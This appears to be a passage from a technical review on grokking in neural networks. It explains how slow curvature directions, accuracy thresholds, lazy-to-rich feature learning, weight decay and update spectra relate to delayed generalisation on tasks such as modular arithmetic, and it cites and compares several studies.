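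Unlike Adam, plain gradient descent does not compensate for shrinking gradients. Prieto and colleagues found that its updates eventually became too small to change the stored weights, so they could not demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

Giving the logits a finite target is another way to stop their growth. Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without weight decay by adding the size of the logits to the loss. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that such penalties make logits cluster around finite values in linear classifiers and can induce grokking when the noise is small.

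Growing confidence cannot be the whole explanation of grokking, because models trained with squared loss also grok, and squared loss penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. The orthogonal gradient does not help on every ordinary task. Prieto and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 60.0% to 62.7%. On the larger ImageNet collection it scored 69.0%, against 69.3% for standard training, and it was slightly worse on a language-modelling task.

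## Why test accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly

A slow direction can delay generalisation, but an error that decays exponentially never changes suddenly. In the two-feature model, test accuracy stayed at zero for 23,000 steps and then took another 46,000 to reach 99%. Many published grokking curves look far more abrupt. Part of that abruptness can come from measuring accuracy, which only counts how many predictions fall on the right side of a threshold.

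### Test examples that cross together

In a two-class problem, suppose that only one slow direction, with curvature h, still has any error in it. After k steps an example's margin (its label times the model's output) is

m(k) = m∞ − d exp(−ηhk),

where m∞ is the example's final margin and d is how far the error in the slow direction lowers the margin at the start. If d is larger than m∞, the model gets the example wrong at first and right from step

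k = ln(d/m∞) / (ηh).

*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) uses these crossing times to explain sudden generalisation. Test accuracy at any step is the share of test examples whose crossing time has passed. The examples share the same curvature but differ in the ratio d/m∞. If the ratios range from r₁ to r₂, both above 1, the rise in accuracy lasts ln(r₂/r₁)/(ηh) steps.

Take two sets of five test examples, all with a final margin of 1, and let η = 0.1 and h = 0.001.

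| d, similar examples | Correct from step | d, varied examples | Correct from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20,800 | 2 | 6,900 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 5 | 16,100 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 10 | 23,000 |
| 11 | 24,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 12 | 24,800 | 50 | 39,100 |

Accuracy passes 50% at the same step in both sets, but going from the first correct answer to the last takes about 4,100 steps for the similar examples and 32,200 for the varied ones. If the test loss is the squared distance of each margin from its final value, it halves every 3,500 steps in both sets throughout training. For the similar examples, the loss halves six times before any answer is correct, then falls by only a little over half during the jump in accuracy.

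How sudden the rise looks also depends on the time axis. On a linear axis that ends at step 100,000, the rise takes up 4% of the width for the similar examples and 32% for the varied ones. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000, it takes up 1.5% and 15%, so it looks like a jump even for the varied examples.

The two-feature model resembles the varied set. Some of its test points lie very close to the true boundary and have tiny final margins, which makes their ratios very large. After the plateau, the crossing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 steps, which is why the last few per cent of accuracy took so long.

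With a single slow direction and fixed ratios, halving h doubles both the delay and the length of the rise. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) found a similar link. They fitted the same S-shaped function to the training and test accuracy of each run, using its midpoint to measure the delay and its steepness to measure the sharpness. In Levi's linear model, a longer delay relative to the training time went with a more gradual rise in test accuracy. The same held for a small network trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, with irrelevant random bits added to lengthen the delay.

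For the linear model, Miller and colleagues explain this with the chain rule. The slope of the accuracy curve is the slope of the loss times the sensitivity of accuracy to the loss. That sensitivity is about the same no matter when the loss passes the threshold, but after a long delay the loss is falling more slowly, so accuracy rises more slowly too.

### When accuracy is a function of the loss

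In the linear model of Levi and colleagues, where a correct prediction is one with a squared error below the tolerance, the errors on new inputs follow a normal distribution whose variance is the test loss L, which gives

accuracy = erf(√(tolerance / 2L)),

where erf is the error function. Accuracy therefore carries no information that the loss lacks. From this Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and marks no transition from memorisation to understanding.

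The tolerance affects when test accuracy jumps. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, test accuracy reaches 95% at step 22,900 with a tolerance of 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same training run would reach 95% at step 10,000.

At these settings, test accuracy rises fairly gradually rather than in a jump. When training accuracy reaches 95%, at step 2,400, test accuracy is already 17%. It reaches 25% at step 4,500 and 68% at step 14,700. The loss has to fall about 38-fold for test accuracy to rise from 25% to 95%.

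Accuracy rises much more sharply as the loss falls when the student has more outputs. Levi and colleagues also solve a version in which the student predicts several numbers for each input, and the tolerance applies to the squared error averaged over them. Averaging makes the errors on different test examples more similar, so more of the examples come within the tolerance at about the same time. With 50 outputs, their formula implies that a 36% fall in the loss raises accuracy from 25% to 95%.

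The artefact claim applies only to the jump in accuracy. The delay is real. The test loss lags behind the training loss by thousands of steps, and the student's weights keep approaching the teacher's during the lag, but they do so in the same way before, during and after the rise in accuracy.

### When loss and accuracy come apart

Levi and colleagues call the exact link between accuracy and loss a "useful peculiarity of this model". Classifiers generally have no such link, but the threshold in the accuracy measure can still hide their progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy can stay at zero throughout if one wrong class remains slightly more likely, while the cross-entropy loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena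 Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports the view that grokking often looks striking because of the choice of metric, and compares this with a similar argument about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large language models.

A threshold in the accuracy measure can't fully explain the jump on arithmetic tasks, because it can't produce the rise and sharp drop reported in the test loss. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose until about step 100,000 before it fell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a sharp late drop in the test loss on modular arithmetic, even though the internal circuit that generalises grows gradually during the plateau.

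In the logistic model of Beck and colleagues, test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the useful weight b to σ|w|, the typical size of the noise contribution, but test loss also depends on their absolute sizes. If both equal 1, accuracy is 84% and the test loss is about 0.41. If both equal 10, accuracy is the same, but the loss is about 0.87 because the model assigns higher probability to its wrong answers. Near the threshold at γ = ½, the test loss rises while the noise weights grow and falls once b outgrows them.

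Memorising and generalising are also different solutions in this model, because the noise weights keep causing test errors in the memorising solution, whereas b outgrows them in the generalising one. So the late improvement just below the threshold reflects a real but gradual change in what determines the predictions.

Under gradient descent, test accuracy in this model rises from the start, rather than first staying at chance as it does in the arithmetic experiments. Beck and colleagues regard this difference as superficial. Using Adam with 4,000 examples and γ = 0.495, they obtained a test accuracy curve that stayed near 50% for much of training and then rose.

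### A longer delay with a sharper jump

Amir proves that a longer delay need not mean a softer jump. The argument starts from a model with two training outputs, one learned along a fast direction with curvature h_f and the other along a slow direction with curvature h_s. Their targets are a and b, both outputs start at zero, and the test output is c times the slow one. In the limit of small steps,

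training loss = ½[a² exp(−2ηh_f k) + b² exp(−2ηh_s k)]

test loss = ½c²b² exp(−2ηh_s k).

If b is small enough, the training loss can meet its target E before the slow output has been learned at all. The condition is b² < 2E. Theorem 11.1 then bounds the training time and gives the test time for a target δ exactly:

training time ≤ ln(a²/(2E − b²)) / (2ηh_f)

test time = ln(c²b²/(2δ)) / (2ηh_s).

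This example uses the stretched bowl from the beginning of the report, with a test output that depends only on the slow axis. With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 10, h_f = 1, h_s = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the training loss falls below 0.01 after 23 steps. The test loss falls smoothly from the first step but takes about 23,000 steps to fall below 0.005. The delay grows without limit as h_s approaches zero.

To get a jump, Amir keeps the same training problem and replaces the test output with a classifier. The test inputs z are numbers between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the correct label is the sign of z. The classifier's score after k steps is

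z (1 − 2 exp(−ηh_s k)) + ¼ exp(−ηh_f k),

and its answer is the sign of the score. At the start, the bracket equals −1 and every answer is wrong. The bracket reaches zero at step ln 2/(ηh_s) for all test inputs at once, because the slow direction's d/m∞ is exactly 2 for each of them. Only the remainder of the fast direction separates their crossing times, and by then it has almost vanished. A smaller h_s leaves more time for it to vanish, so the jump comes later and is also shorter.

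For h_f = 1 and η = 0.1, the formulas in Theorem 12.4 and Corollary 12.5 give:

| h_s | Step of the jump | Longest possible rise from 0% to 100%, in steps | Largest fall in test loss during the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

If the rise in accuracy takes less than one step, ordinary gradient descent would normally correct all the test answers in a single step. The test loss, half the squared distance between the score and z, falls smoothly from about 4.7 to about 1.17 (7/6) by the time of the jump. As h_s goes to zero, the delay grows without limit, while the duration of the jump and the fall in loss during it both go to zero.

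The model's test accuracy rises late and suddenly even though its features never change during training, so such a rise alone is not evidence that a network has changed how it represents its inputs. However, Amir chose the test classifier to produce this behaviour and presents the theorem as an existence result, not as a description of ordinary networks.

The narrowing also depends on the ratios being equal. If they ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 instead of all being 2, the rise at h_s = 0.05 would last about 20 steps instead of 0.1, and its length would grow in proportion to 1/h_s, as the delay does. Real test examples are unlikely to have identical ratios, so a single slow direction will usually produce the more gradual jumps that Miller and colleagues measured. A network whose jump gets shorter as its delay gets longer would need another mechanism to bring the crossing times closer together.

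### What training alone cannot reveal

These crossing times depend on the test inputs as well as on the training curvature. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) show how to separate the two by tracking the model's outputs on the training set instead of its weights. The "signal channel" consists of the combinations of these outputs along which training has reduced the loss, and the "reservoir" consists of those along which it has not. They prove that an error in the reservoir has no effect on how training changes the predictions on any test set.

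When the features are fixed, a slow direction stays close to the reservoir until about step 1/(ηh). Leaving it is not enough for generalisation because, as Amir points out, progress on the training outputs may barely affect the test outputs, or may move them away from the correct answers.

A small linear model makes this concrete. Its two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a target of 1 for both, and its weights start at zero. The two weights then grow equally towards 1. Consider three possible test inputs, all with a positive correct label:

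| Test input | Output during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | correct from the first step |
| (−1, −1) | negative | always wrong |
| (1, −1) | zero | training has no effect |

The training run is the same in every case, so the loss, the gradients, the weights and all the eigenvalues are the same too. No formula based on them alone could be used to predict whether or when the model will generalise. This is the argument behind Theorem 13.13 and Corollary 13.14 in Amir's paper. More precise measurements of training would not help, because the missing information is about the test inputs.

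The theorem allows any test inputs and labels, including ones that contradict the rule in the training data. If the training and test examples come from the same source, though, the training set contains evidence about the test set. Litman and Guo rely on this assumption to estimate the test loss without separate test data. In effect, they check whether an update computed from the other examples in a batch also lowers the loss on the one left out. Grokking experiments that split a table at random have a similar symmetry between training and test examples, so the theorem does not rule out predicting their grokking times.

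Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, tested how much the split matters in a real network. They trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. With a random split, it grokked as usual. They then kept each sum a + b in the same set as its mirror image b + a, without changing the network, the optimizer or the number of training examples. Over ten runs with different splits, test accuracy stayed low and the test loss did not fall. When they kept fewer of the mirrored pairs together, grokking gradually returned as the share approached 70%. (A random split keeps about half of them together.)

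Spikes in the training loss, which earlier work had linked to grokking, also appeared in the runs that never generalised, so they did not reliably predict generalisation. But the two splits differed in their training examples as well as their test sets. If a + b and b + a count as one fact, a random half of the table contains about 3,500 distinct facts and the mirrored half only about 2,400. Since small reductions in data can greatly lengthen the delay on such tasks, the network trained on the mirrored half may have had too little information to generalise, or too little time. Tian and colleagues likewise suggest that the information in the training set matters more than the number of examples.

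In the slow-direction account, a small training eigenvalue therefore doesn't determine the grokking time by itself. It sets the time scale, 1/(ηh), but the test inputs determine how many multiples of 1/(ηh) pass before accuracy rises. For a single slow direction, this number is ln(d/m∞), which can differ between test examples. If the direction does not affect the test outputs, its eigenvalue has no effect on the grokking time.

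Even the order in which directions finish can differ from the order of their eigenvalues. When several directions contribute separately to the test loss, Amir shows that each contribution falls below its tolerance after

ln(starting contribution / tolerance) / (2ηh) steps.

At η = 0.1, a direction with curvature h = 0.002 that starts at 100 times its tolerance needs about 11,500 steps to reach it. A direction with half that curvature needs only about 2,000 steps if it starts at 1.5 times its tolerance. Predicting a grokking time from the curvature of the training loss therefore also requires measuring how much each slow direction changes the test outputs, and whether it moves them towards the right answers.

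## When the network's features change during training

The timing formulas so far assume that the slow or null directions stay fixed, but in a neural network they can turn during training. Kim uses this to explain why the components along null directions that were computed at one step and then held fixed shrank more slowly than predicted. A network may also start without the features it needs, in which case training longer along its initial slow directions will not make it generalise.

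To make this precise, let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights for an input x, a list of how strongly a small change in each weight would move the output. If the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, then

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + φ(x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

This is a linear model with input features φ(x). Training is lazy while φ barely changes and rich once it changes substantially. In lazy training, all the earlier results for linear models apply, and the eigenvalues can be computed before training starts. The dot products φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) between pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel. On the training set, its non-zero eigenvalues match those of the data covariance of φ, apart from a factor of n, so the slow directions stay fixed if the kernel does.

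### What fixed features cannot learn

For modular addition, lazy training needs a sizeable share of the table to generalise, however long it runs. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues prove this from a symmetry in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024). The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every symbol. Shuffling the symbols and the answers therefore produces a table exactly as hard to learn as the real one. A lazy network's features are fixed before it sees any data, so the same features would have to work for all the shuffled tables. With a small training set, the network can form too few combinations of those features to do well on most of the tables.

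For addition modulo p, the theorem gives a constant C such that a model trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The bound holds no matter how the model weights its training examples, so neither longer training nor weight decay can bring the error below it. A wide enough lazy network can still fit its training set perfectly, which is the first stage of grokking.

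Rich training can require less data. If a network classifies its training pairs with nearly the widest margin possible given the size of its largest weight, it needs only about p^(5/3) pairs to generalise, up to logarithmic factors. This share of the table shrinks as p grows.

At the sizes used in experiments, the two requirements are harder to tell apart. For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table, before applying any constant factor. The theorem doesn't specify C, so we can't conclude from it that the half of the table used in Power and colleagues' division run would have been too small for lazy training. The theorem also concerns squared error, and a model with a large squared error can still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding result holds for accuracy.

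The experiments support the argument more directly. In a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy in the two-layer network, although test accuracy took longer to rise. The argument and experiments give a reason why generalisation can't happen until the kernel changes, but they don't predict when it will change.

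### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, had already proposed that a network groks when it first fits its data with its initial features and changes them only later. Their main example is small enough to analyse. The inputs have D independent Gaussian components of variance 1/D, and the target is y = ½(bᵀx)² for a fixed vector b. The network has N hidden units and computes

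f(x) = (A/N) Σ φ(wᵢᵀx), with φ(u) = u + (q/2)u².

Here φ is the response of a single unit, A scales the output, and q sets how strongly the initial features represent quadratic functions. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and 2q²/D² for most quadratic ones, including nearly all of the target. (The square on q comes from the paper's appendix; the main text omits it.)

With D = 100 and q = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.00005, so a lazy network would learn the quadratic functions 200 times more slowly. With unlimited data, this would be an ordinary slow direction. But there are 5,050 quadratic terms in 100 dimensions, and a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to find the right combination. Given a few hundred examples, it eventually fits them all but still learns the wrong function. A rich network can turn its weight vectors towards b, which requires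 on the order of D examples.

Kumar and colleagues trained this network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss rose at first because the network used linear functions, which don't help fit a purely quadratic target. It fell once the weight vectors had started to line up with b. The network grokked with 120 examples and never generalised with 50. With 500, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

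Changing either A or q could lengthen or remove the delay. When A is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. Dividing the learning rate by A² kept the initial learning speed the same. Increasing A lengthened the delay, and in the limit of large A the network kept its initial features and generalised poorly. Lowering q also lengthened the delay but improved the final test loss, since the network then had to learn better features.

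In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used an eigenvector of the initial kernel as the training labels. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised. With fixed features, a smaller eigenvalue would only have slowed the fit to the training labels, so the eigenvalue alone does not explain the delay between fitting and generalising. The experiment shows that the initial spectrum affects whether a network groks, but they derive no formula for when it does, and they list the lack of a theory of training time as a limitation.

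The same account covers grokking without weight decay. A two-layer network trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23 grokked under plain gradient descent while the total size of its weights increased. But the delay was mild. In one such run, training accuracy was perfect by step 2,000 and the network generalised between steps 3,000 and 4,000. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it remained unsettled whether weight size has any causal role.

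Changing A also controlled the delay on MNIST and in a transformer that learned modular addition. But in the transformer, the loss departed from the lazy approximation early in training, well before the network generalised. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to weight decay and conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. Mohamadi and colleagues found a lazy early phase in a transformer, but they trained it by gradient descent with almost no regularisation, whereas Kumar and colleagues used AdamW.

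### A circuit that grows before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a transformer learns. They trained it on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at five different frequencies. To add a and b it combines the two angles with the usual trigonometric identities, and it then scores each possible answer c by

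cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five values of k.

All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing these key frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Two measures based on this result track the circuit over the training run. The restricted loss is computed with only the key frequencies kept, and the excluded loss with those frequencies removed. By these measures, the circuit formed gradually while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped later, in a "cleanup" phase in which weight decay removed the memorised part of the solution.

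The order is even clearer in a related network that learned another group operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) dates circuit formation in that network to epochs 2,200–87,000, during which training and test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell only during cleanup, between epochs 87,000 and 120,000.

The cleanup resembles the forgetting in the linear models, but a fixed null direction cannot easily explain the timing. In the modulo-113 run the learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay 1, so a weight that received no gradient would shrink with a time constant of 1,000 steps. The network generalised after about 10,000 steps, by which point such a weight would have shrunk about 22,000-fold. The training loss more likely maintained the memorised solution until the circuit could replace it.

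Gradual growth alone does not rule out a slow direction, since the error in the two-feature model also decays smoothly during the plateau. But here the network builds up waves that its random starting weights hardly contained, whereas the linear models adjust the weights on features they already have. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the key frequencies, so their measures can be calculated only after a run has ended.

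In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan separated the growth of the features from the moment when the network uses them. They trained 20 one-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500–12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. Every network kept perfect training accuracy, and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

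At intervals they also fitted a new output layer to the current features, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. The refitted layer passed 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did. So the features could already support generalisation by then, and part of the remaining delay came from the network's own output layer.

The optimizer in these runs takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient. The time constant 1/(ηh) is derived for steps proportional to the gradient, so it does not apply. The weights can therefore move quickly while the loss stays nearly flat, so a long plateau in the loss does not by itself indicate a small eigenvalue.

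### The same delay without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed slow convergence from the problem entirely. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel predictor, by solving a set of linear equations.
2. Measure how strongly the fitted outputs respond to each combination of inputs, averaged over the training examples.
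3. Rescale the inputs to emphasise the combinations that matter most, and start again.

The training loss is zero at every iteration. There is no learning rate, and solving the equations fits every direction fully at once. Yet on arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat for about eight iterations before test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

Meanwhile, the features were improving steadily. The matrix that rescales the inputs developed blocks in which each entry depends only on the difference between two numbers modulo 61, or in some versions on their sum. This pattern, called circulant, encodes the cyclic order of the numbers, which the arbitrary symbols don't show. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears after a suitable reordering of the numbers. The matrix's distance from this pattern shrank almost linearly over the first ten iterations.

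Mallinar and colleagues then supplied the pattern from the start by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix. This allowed an ordinary kernel predictor with fixed features to learn modular addition and multiplication. The result is consistent with the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues, which covers only features that treat all symbols alike. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs on the original inputs.

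These experiments show that slow gradient directions are not necessary for grokking on modular arithmetic, but they do not rule out a role for such directions when a network learns by gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues point out that a network needs some remaining training error to keep changing its features. How fast that error changes them could still depend on an eigenvalue.

### An eigenvalue for the embeddings

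An earlier theory has an eigenvalue of this kind. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that learns ordinary addition. The model gives each number i a trainable vector Eᵢ, called its embedding. To add two numbers, it sums their embeddings and passes the result to a small network called the decoder, which produces the answer.

Suppose that the training set contains both 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. The decoder must give the same answer to E₁ + E₃ and E₂ + E₂. If it never gives the same answer to two different vectors, those sums must be equal. Each such pair of training examples therefore adds an equation between embeddings. Liu and colleagues replace the true training loss with an effective loss that measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying these equations:

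effective loss = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σ|Eₖ|²,

where the average runs over all pairs of training examples with i + j = m + n. The loss is close to quadratic once it is small, and the slow-direction formula then applies to the embeddings themselves.

Two of the eigenvalues are always zero, because the equations stay satisfied when every embedding moves by the same amount, and also when the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, whatever the spacing. Neither harms generalisation, since evenly spaced embeddings solve every addition problem. The slowest error that has to disappear belongs to the third eigenvalue, written here as h₃ (λ₃ in the paper) because λ stands for weight decay. The predicted time constant for this error is 1/(ηh₃) steps.

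The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to show how this depends on the data. They have ten possible sums, counting 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 as one. With the total squared size of the embeddings set to 1 and η = 0.01, the effective loss gives:

| Missing from training | Equations left | h₃ | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 4.0 | 25 steps |
| 2 + 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 36 steps |
| 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

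If only 2 + 2 is missing from the training data, the other two equations still force the embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. E₂ + E₂ then equals E₁ + E₃, so the model answers 2 + 2 correctly without having seen it. If both sums are missing, the embeddings can satisfy the one remaining equation without being evenly spaced.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that h₃ is usually zero when the training set contains less than about 40% of the sums. Above that share, h₃ tends to rise with more data, so the predicted time falls. Trained networks also showed a threshold near 40%. The theory gives a reason for the steep effect of data that Power and colleagues saw, which the weight-decay law does not explain.

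The timing matched less closely. In a one-dimensional example, the embeddings formed an evenly spaced line after about three time constants, both in the theory and in the trained network. Across training sets of different sizes, the predicted and measured times decreased together, but Liu and colleagues call the agreement only qualitative. They suggest the differences arise because the effective loss leaves out the decoder.

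One can compute the eigenvalue h₃ from the list of training examples before training starts, so it gives a real prediction of when the embeddings become regular. The measured time ends when more than 95% of the possible equations hold, whatever the training and test accuracy. In other experiments, changing the decoder's learning rate or weight decay moved the model between prompt generalisation, grokking, permanent memorisation and failure to fit. Neither setting appears in h₃, so h₃ cannot determine whether the training and test accuracy curves will have a gap between them.

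### Weight decay as the speed of feature learning

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) includes the output layer in its analysis and divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Each hidden unit then learns a feature separately. Finally, the units interact, and the gradient directs them towards features the network has not yet learned.

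Weight decay connects the first two stages. Without it, the output layer can fit the data perfectly, which leaves no error to change the hidden layer. A small weight decay λ leaves an error proportional to λ, so the hidden layer's gradient is also proportional to λ. In Tian's words, weight decay becomes "the *learning rate* of the feature learning process".

In the second stage, each hidden unit moves uphill on a function that measures how strongly its output correlates with the labels. For modular addition with squaring units, Tian proves that every peak of this function is a wave of a single frequency, the kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues found. With modulus M, a random sample of about M ln M of the M² pairs is enough to preserve these peaks. This share of the pairs is proportional to ln M/M, which falls by a factor of about 3.6 between M = 23 and M = 127. In trained networks,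 the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this law closely.

With modulus 71 and 40% of the table used for training, networks grokked with weight decay λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. The output weights moved first and the hidden weights later, as the theory predicts. Grokking does not always require weight decay, because the hidden layer can also receive a useful gradient before the output layer has finished fitting. Tian gives this explanation for the runs that Kumar and colleagues did without weight decay.

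The scaling laws concern the amount of data, and Tian states that the analysis does not include the time between stages. A small eigenvalue does not cause the delay in this analysis either, because it approximates the curvature of the output layer as equal in every direction, so the layer has no slow direction.

Pracher and colleagues do derive a time, from an eigenvalue that grows. They follow the curvature h along one useful frequency in a two-layer network trained with squared loss. After the initial fit, the error left by weight decay strengthens the features at this frequency, which raises h, while weight decay itself pulls h down. When λ is much smaller than h, their equation becomes

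dh/dt = 2λ(h∞²/h − h),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps and h∞ is the value at which the two effects balance. The square of h then approaches its final value exponentially. If h starts at h₀, and test accuracy reaches its target when h reaches some critical value h_c, the delay in steps is

k ≈ ln[(h∞² − h₀²)/(h∞² − h_c²)] / (4ηλ).

The initial eigenvalue h₀ has little effect on the delay here. If h_c is 90% of h∞, lowering h₀ from 10% to 1% of h∞ lengthens the delay by only 0.6%. If the slow direction were fixed, the same change would lengthen the delay tenfold.

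The formula predicts how the delay scales with η and λ, but not how long it will last in a new network. Both h∞ and h_c depend on how strongly the remaining error changes the features and on when the test answers become correct, and the theory does not provide these values before training. It also assumes that the strength of the error's effect on the features stays constant.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarise an earlier result that estimates when a network leaves lazy training without using an eigenvalue. If the network starts with large weights and has a small weight decay λ, it leaves after a time of order (1/λ) ln(initial scale). Both λ and the initial scale are known before training, but the formula gives only the order of magnitude of the time.

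The measured time to generalise can also depart from 1/(ηλ) scaling. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a power law to 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers trained on modular arithmetic. The time to generalise varied as η^(−0.50) and λ^(−0.64), rather than with the exponents of −1 that the simple law predicts. It depended far more on the amount of data, with an exponent of −2.04, so doubling the training set cut this time to about a quarter. The fit accounts for 73% of the variation between runs, but its exponents were estimated from the finished runs, not derived from any eigenvalue.

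## What spectra measured in real networks show

Most of the eigenvalues discussed so far come from models simple enough to solve exactly. Researchers have also measured spectra in networks that grok, but mostly those of gradient matrices and recent weight updates. They have seldom measured the curvature eigenvalues h that give the time constant 1/(ηh).

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob measured the singular values of the hidden layer's gradient matrix in a two-layer ReLU network learning addition modulo 97. The largest was far above the smallest throughout training, and they present this imbalance as the cause of the delay in generalisation.

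The curvature in the linear models predicts the delay even though it is constant. But no formula like 1/(ηh) gives the delay from the singular values of a gradient, which depend on the remaining error as well as the curvature.

Gradient matrices can also be badly conditioned for a reason unrelated to grokking. Each training example adds a rank-one matrix, a column times a row, to a layer's gradient. A batch of 32 examples, the size Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob used for another task, therefore gives at most 32 non-zero singular values, however wide the layer is. Connecting the spectrum with the timing would require comparing networks whose singular values are unequal to different degrees and checking whether their delays differ accordingly. Training with an optimizer that evens out the singular values is a more direct test than measuring the spectrum.

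### The gap between recent updates

Most of the measured update spectra come from a series of papers by a single researcher, Xu, published in 2026. In the main experiments, Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the network grokked four of them (addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b²), reaching 90% test accuracy after about 1,900–3,400 steps. On the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, its test accuracy never rose above 78%. Xu trained the network on each operation with three random seeds, and again without weight decay.

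Xu tracked the gap between the second and third squared singular values in the spectrum of ten successive updates. In all 12 grokking runs, the gap narrowed between memorisation and generalisation, by a factor of 15 to 111 (40 on average). When Xu trained networks on the same four operations without weight decay, the gap narrowed in one of 12 runs.

Those controls had neither weight decay nor grokking, so the gap might reflect weight decay. A better control keeps the weight decay and uses an operation that the network never learns. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) includes six such runs, and the gap narrowed in one of them. This suggests that the gap is related to generalisation, though six runs on two operations is a small sample.

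The two papers disagree about the exceptional control. Both mention an event at step 41,700, but one attributes it to a run without weight decay that grokked very late, and the other to an operation the network never learned. The late grokking would count as a success for the signal, and the unlearned operation as a false alarm.

The gap also depends on the size of the updates. If every update became 6.3 times smaller, the gap would narrow 40-fold even though the relative strengths of the directions stayed the same. Xu gets the 40-fold figure by dividing the gap's early peak by its value at the step where the network generalises, so nobody can calculate it before that step.

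The leading update directions do seem related to the solution. When Xu slightly changed the weights of a network trained on addition along these directions, the effect on the network's internal state varied with the sum as a wave with one dominant frequency. The addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues worked out is also built from such waves.

### When the order of two steps matters

Another of Xu's signals tests whether two gradient steps give the same result in either order. Let two batches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and curvature matrices H_A and H_B. A step on A followed by a step on B ends at a slightly different point from the reverse order. Xu divides the distance between the two end points by the lengths of both steps and calls the result the commutator defect. For small steps,

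defect ≈ |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|).

The defect is zero if the loss has no curvature, so Xu uses it as a low-compute substitute for measuring curvature. But it is not an eigenvalue, and it belongs to none of the four kinds of spectra. Two identical batches would give a defect of zero however curved the loss surface was. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient and the denominator contains two, so the defect can also rise because the gradients shrink once the network has fitted its training set.

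Xu dates the start of the defect's rise to the first step at which it exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In the 12 grokking runs, this came 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The defect eventually grew at least 500-fold in these runs, compared with 30- to 50-fold for the two operations that the network never learned. A 30-fold rise also passes the tenfold threshold, and the early parts of the curves overlapped. Xu concedes that the size of the defect separates the two groups only in retrospect. Without weight decay, the defect accelerated similarly for the four learnable operations, but the network did not generalise.

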